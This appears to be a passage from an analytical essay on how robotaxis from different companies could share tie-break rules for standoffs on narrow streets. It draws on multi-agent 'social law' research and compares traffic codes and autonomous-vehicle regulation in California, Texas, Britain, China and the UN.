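A car can also signal to others without a radio. Indicators show which way a driver means to turn, and engineers have proposed a lamp that shows when software is driving. SAE's recommended practice J3134 proposes blue-green for this lamp, a colour that other vehicle lights don't normally use. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise marker lights for its automated cars.

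Such a lamp would let a Waymo recognise when software is driving a Tesla and follow a separate rule with it. It would also show human drivers which cars are likely to give way, and some drivers might take advantage.

The lamp doesn't show what the car will do next. A separate light could show that the car is yielding, but two cars might both switch it on and keep waiting. Sounds meant for people can also cause problems between cars, as Waymo's neighbours in San Francisco found when its parked cars began honking at each other. A useful signal between driving systems would need written rules for what the signal means and how the receiver should respond, and a tie-break for when both send it at once.

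## Traffic law and the approval of driverless fleets

Two cars that signal at the same moment need a tie-break rule set before they meet. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, argued that designers should settle many conflicts in advance. Traffic codes already settle many of them, but legislators wrote these codes for people, who can wave each other through when the rules don't cover a situation. Regulators have since added permits, reporting duties and approval tests for driverless cars. These deal mostly with one company at a time, so they rarely help to decide which of two companies' cars should back up.

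### Laws for robots with different programmers

Shoham and Tennenholtz had in mind a Stanford University plan to put about 100 mobile robots in one building, each programmed by a different member of a department. A single programmer could plan every encounter but might have to rework the programs whenever a robot was added or removed. If the robots settled each conflict as it arose, by negotiating or by appealing to a central controller, the number of conflicts could overwhelm them. Waymo's remote staff were similarly overwhelmed during the San Francisco power cut.

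The alternative was a social law, meaning a restriction that every programmer builds in and can assume that all the others have built in too. Shoham and Tennenholtz tried out two such laws for robots on a grid. One sends every robot along the same winding route through all the squares. No robots collide, but on a 100-by-100 grid a robot may need nearly 10,000 moves to reach the square next to it. The better law works like a system of one-way streets:

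- Neighbouring streets run in opposite directions.
- At a junction, the robot that arrives first goes first.
- If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column goes before the one travelling along a row.

With some further rules for the blocks between the streets, robots avoid collisions and deadlocks and can still take routes close to the shortest. Shoham and Tennenholtz warned that simply giving way to the right quickly leads to deadlock, as it does when four cars reach an all-way stop together. Their streets are one-way, so each junction has only two approaches and one robot always has priority.

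These robots have an advantage over cars because they move in step, one square at a time, and can't disagree about which arrived first. The proofs also assume that every programmer obeys the law. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, pointed out that obeying some laws may be irrational when each agent has a different designer. A law is stable only if no agent has a reason to break it while the other obeys it.

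Tennenholtz assumed cautious agents that judge each option by its worst outcome. In the go-or-wait game, the worst outcome is −10 for going and 0 for waiting, so two such cars both wait and get nothing. A law giving priority to the car on the right is stable, as any priority rule is in that game, so a common tie-break would need little policing once companies had adopted it. A law that both cars must wait for remote staff would not be stable, because either car could get 3 by going while the other waited.

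### Where traffic codes leave room

Traffic codes include many social laws of this kind, such as keeping to one side and stopping at red lights. They are less complete on narrow streets, where the answer depends heavily on the place:

| Place | Rule when two vehicles meet and only one can pass | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Texas (Transportation Code, section 545.052) | Each driver keeps right and gives the other half the road, or as much as possible | Who backs up when neither can give enough |
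| California (Vehicle Code, section 21661) | On a hill, the driver going down yields, and backs up if necessary | What to do on a flat street |
| Great Britain (Highway Code, rule 155) | On a single-track road, drivers use passing places and give way to traffic coming uphill when they can | Who reverses on the level when both are equally far from a passing place |
| China (2004 traffic regulations, article 48) | The driver whose side is clear goes first, unless the other has already entered the narrow stretch | What to do when parked cars line both sides and both drivers have entered |

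The Texas rule would have helped little in the October standoff in Austin, because a driver can give up as much road as possible and still block the street. The Chinese rule is much closer to a tie-break, but it wouldn't have settled that standoff either if both sides had already entered.

Even the California rule requires a developer to choose the slope at which a street counts as a hill. The statute covers "any grade", but a car's sensors and maps measure slope with some error. Suppose one company's cars treat a street as a hill from a slope of 1%, and another company's cars from 3%. On a 2% slope, the first company's car backs up if it is facing downhill. If it is facing uphill, it waits for the other car to back up, but the other car treats the street as flat and may also wait.

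Other provisions are vague on purpose. Germany's traffic code forbids drivers to obstruct others more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. A human driver can judge this on the spot, but a developer has to turn it into a specific rule, such as backing up after waiting 10 seconds. If two developers both choose 10 seconds, their cars will reverse at the same time when they are blocking each other, even though neither company has clearly misread the law.

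Local customs can also conflict with traffic law. In Pittsburgh, the first driver waiting to turn left often goes as soon as the light turns green, and oncoming drivers let them, although Pennsylvania law requires the turning driver to yield. If the turning car follows the custom and the oncoming car follows the law, both go, and in the reverse case both wait.

California limits a developer's freedom to follow such customs. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of its rules for commercial fleets, requires a company to certify that its system is designed to comply with the Vehicle Code and local ordinances "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of people in the car or on the road. A developer might argue that following a custom is safer because human drivers expect it, but that argument is much weaker when the car breaks a rule only to save time.

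### Notices and permits in California

California's main new enforcement tool is the notice of noncompliance. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic rule can issue one to the company. The company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. The tool comes from AB 1777, which became law on 27 September 2024, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024). The law needed regulations to take effect, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that these were approved on 28 April 2026.

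The notice works better for a car that runs a red light than for two cars stuck waiting for each other. An officer has to identify the rule that the car seems to have broken, and a car that waits for another to move may not have broken one. The officer could perhaps cite both cars for blocking traffic, but neither company would learn what to change. The officer also has to record the time, place and licence plate, but not which company's car was in front of it.

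The DMV can ask a company for more information about an incident, including the software version, any video and details of the other vehicles involved. It could therefore question Waymo and Zoox about the same standoff and compare their answers, which outsiders can't do.

The law doesn't attach a fine to a notice. Under the full text in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), a notice also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest it. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reports criticism that the law doesn't specify what happens to a company after it receives a notice. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies autonomous vehicle safety, is less troubled by the missing fine. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, he says that a ticket for several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company". The DMV has stronger tools. It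 can reduce a company's fleet size, operating area or hours, or require a person on board.

A less prominent part of AB 1777 may do more to help two stuck cars. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Their remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. A police officer at a standoff can therefore call both companies and tell one to back up its car, whatever software the cars run. But this takes up an officer each time, and the word "or" might let a company comply by only immobilising a car that has already stopped.

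In May 2026, a woman was stuck behind two Waymos for 50 minutes. Motor1 points out that this happened a few weeks before either a notice or an order to move a car was possible. An order to move one of the cars might have freed her, whereas a notice would only have recorded the problem.

None of the California DMV's rules for commercial fleets deals specifically with encounters between different companies' cars. The department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that no single safety standard exists for driving systems. It chose to have each company describe the standards and methods it used. This is reasonable for braking or cybersecurity, where two good methods can coexist, but cars that use different methods to decide who goes first can block a street, even if each method is good on its own.

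### Federal, international and British rules

In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates vehicles, while states license drivers and local governments regulate road use. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* reports that driverless cars have blurred this division and that Congress has passed no law to clarify it. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would establish federal safety standards and strengthen NHTSA's authority, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The administration is also working on performance standards for autonomous vehicles.

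NHTSA can already investigate a driving system and seek a recall, which it finds easier than writing a new rule. A recall works well when one company's cars do something dangerous. But when two companies' cars each behave sensibly on their own and interact badly with each other, it is unclear which of them has the defect.

NHTSA also leads the US delegation to the United Nations forum that adopted two sets of rules on driving systems in June 2026. The first is a global technical regulation. Each member country is expected to start bringing such a regulation into national law, in whole or in part, but can decline if it gives its reason in writing (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). The second is a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, a group that doesn't include the United States. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July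 2026, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. It was therefore not yet in force in early December, but the secretary of the UN working group expected it to be by January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

Under these rules, a driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a safety-assurance approach, in which a company presents evidence for its whole system instead of meeting fixed performance figures. This approach gives developers freedom to innovate, but the careful-driver standard can't determine which of two cars should go when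 both have an equal claim, because two careful drivers would each be willing to wait.

The most relevant clause concerns unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal to clarify that normal interaction doesn't breach it. A car may join from an on-ramp, slow for a traffic light or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though other drivers have to adjust their speed. If two companies' cars block a street for twenty minutes, they surely disrupt traffic unreasonably. But each company could reply that its car was only waiting for the other, which is normal for the first few seconds. So the clause can give both companies a reason to fix the problem, but it doesn't provide a common solution.

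The British government planned to bring the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 fully into force in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally before the government authorises it as self-driving. The Act also requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each of the cars that got stuck near Tower Bridge might have met that standard, since a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone and giving way is usually legal.

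### China after the Wuhan stoppage

A government can quickly restrict every company at once, as China did in 2026. On 31 March, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours. A few weeks later, the national government suspended new permits for autonomous driving. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reported in May, citing Bloomberg, that companies couldn't add to their fleets, start new tests or expand to other cities.

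All the stopped cars belonged to Baidu, so the stoppage wasn't caused by different companies' cars failing to agree on who goes first. The suspension still affected Baidu's competitors, and it limited encounters between different companies' cars by keeping fleets from growing. But a pause doesn't give developers a common rule, so their cars could have the same incompatible habits when it ends.

A government that can stop every fleet from growing could presumably also require every fleet to use the same tie-break. China's rule for narrow roads would be a natural starting point because it already covers much of the problem and also applies to human drivers.

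### Who could order a common tie-break

In most places, the power to order a tie-break seems to exist, or a legislature could create it.

| Place | Who could act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| California | The legislature could amend the Vehicle Code, or the DMV could adopt a performance standard | The DMV's standards have to be necessary for safe operation, which is harder to show for delays than for crashes |
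| Texas | The legislature could amend the Transportation Code | Austin can't easily act alone, because a 2017 state law restricts cities from regulating automated driving |
| United States | Congress could pass a law, or NHTSA could try to write a vehicle standard | States usually decide right of way |
| Great Britain | Ministers could use the safety principles or revise the Highway Code | Principles may be too general, and parts of the Highway Code are only advice |
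| Countries using the UN rules | National authorities could agree on guidance | Each country keeps its own traffic law |
| China | The national government could amend its traffic regulations | A rule for narrow roads must also suit human drivers |

The UN forum is preparing guidance on its new rules. One aim, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), is for manufacturers, authorities and inspectors to apply the rules in the same way. The guidance could be a good place to define when two cars are stuck, even if each country then decided which one should move.

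California's legislature probably has the most direct way to set a shared convention. Companies must certify that they will update their systems by the date on which any relevant change to the Vehicle Code or a local ordinance takes effect. If the legislature added a rule for flat, narrow streets, Waymo, Zoox and any other company with a permit would have to adopt it by the same day. No company would need to adopt the rule before the others and risk a mismatch. Federal regulations would still prevail if they conflicted with the state's rule.

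### A regulator, an industry agreement or a dominant fleet

A rule from a regulator has the advantage of covering companies that don't yet exist. A new company can read it before putting its first car on the road, and human drivers and the police can learn it too. But regulators see few of the relevant encounters, since a standoff without a crash doesn't enter the federal crash data. They may also write a rule that seems precise to a lawyer but that two engineers could follow while measuring arrival in different ways. If neighbouring states chose different rules, cars crossing the border would need to switch between them.

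Engineers from the companies could probably write a better definition, because they have the logs and know what their sensors can measure. Waymo and Zoox already work together on IEEE's standards. An agreement between companies could also cover several countries and change faster than a statute. Tesla might not join, but if most other robotaxis followed the tie-break, Tesla would have good reason to follow it too, just as drivers keep to the right because other drivers do.

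Competition law makes such an agreement riskier. Competitors may usually set technical standards together, but they may not use them to weaken competition. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. In a US case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a rival's plastic pipes.

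A tie-break could favour some companies in less obvious ways. If the larger vehicle always went first, a company with small cars would have to wait more often. In the go-or-wait game, its cars would score an average of 2 per encounter and the other company's would score 3, while a neutral rule would give both 2.5. A neutral rule written in open meetings and available to any company would carry much less legal risk. The companies would also need to avoid discussing fares and expansion plans. A regulator could reduce the risk further by convening the talks and adopting the result, although the companies would then lose some of the speed that made an agreement attractive.

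Driving could also become more uniform without any agreement if one company came to dominate the market. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law-review article, argues that economies of scale and network effects could concentrate the market, as they have for ride-hailing. If robotaxis from two companies meet at random, half of their meetings are between cars from different companies when the fleets are the same size, but only 9.5% are when one company has 95% of the cars. The smaller company would also have a strong reason to copy the larger one's driving habits.

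A dominant company could set the rules without a committee and test them in millions of encounters. Standoffs would still happen, though, because cars running identical software have trouble settling which one should yield. One of the article's authors was riding in a Waymo that couldn't change lanes because the Waymo beside it wouldn't let it in. A single fleet can also fail all at once, as Baidu's did in Wuhan. And the dominant company could change its cars' driving habits overnight to suit itself, leaving competitors' cars following the old conventions until their next software release.

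The article's main concern is what a monopoly would do to passengers, and it recommends that regulators keep the market open to new companies. It also says that independently developed driving systems could eventually be combined into something safer than one company's system. Both are good reasons not to rely on one company's dominance to break ties. But if regulators keep several companies on the road, cars from different developers will meet more often, and a shared rule will matter more.

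### Fixing a poor rule too early

Regulators have a political reason to act soon. *Regulating Robotaxis* argues that new requirements will become harder to impose once robotaxis are popular, as cities found with Uber. The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows which tie-break works best, because companies don't publish how their cars' standoffs begin or end.

California's hill rule, which makes the car facing downhill reverse, shows how a simple rule can produce a poor result. Suppose that car has four cars behind it and the car facing uphill has none. Five cars must reverse when one would have been enough. If each takes ten seconds and they must reverse one at a time, the street clears in 50 seconds instead of 10. A rule based on queue length would work better here, but only if both cars could detect both queues. Even so, the hill rule is better than a twenty-minute standoff.

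One way to limit the damage is to regulate as little as possible. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing the law that restricts agents least while still letting them achieve their goals, which leaves them the most freedom to adapt. For cars, a minimal law might apply only after two of them had been stopped nose to nose for ten seconds. Developers could decide how their cars handle all other encounters, and a regulator could shorten or lengthen the wait as evidence came in.

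Poor rules are also easier to replace when software does the driving. Sweden took years to prepare for its switch from the left side of the road to the right on 3 September 1967, because every driver had to change on the same day. Robotaxi companies could change their tie-breaking rules with a software update. In California, a manufacturer may not let a privately owned autonomous car drive itself on public roads until the car has the required updates.

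That requirement wouldn't apply to a Tesla running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which doesn't count as autonomous under California law because it needs a person to monitor it. If the state changed its tie-break rule before Tesla updated its software, the person in the driver's seat would have to know the new rule and take over.
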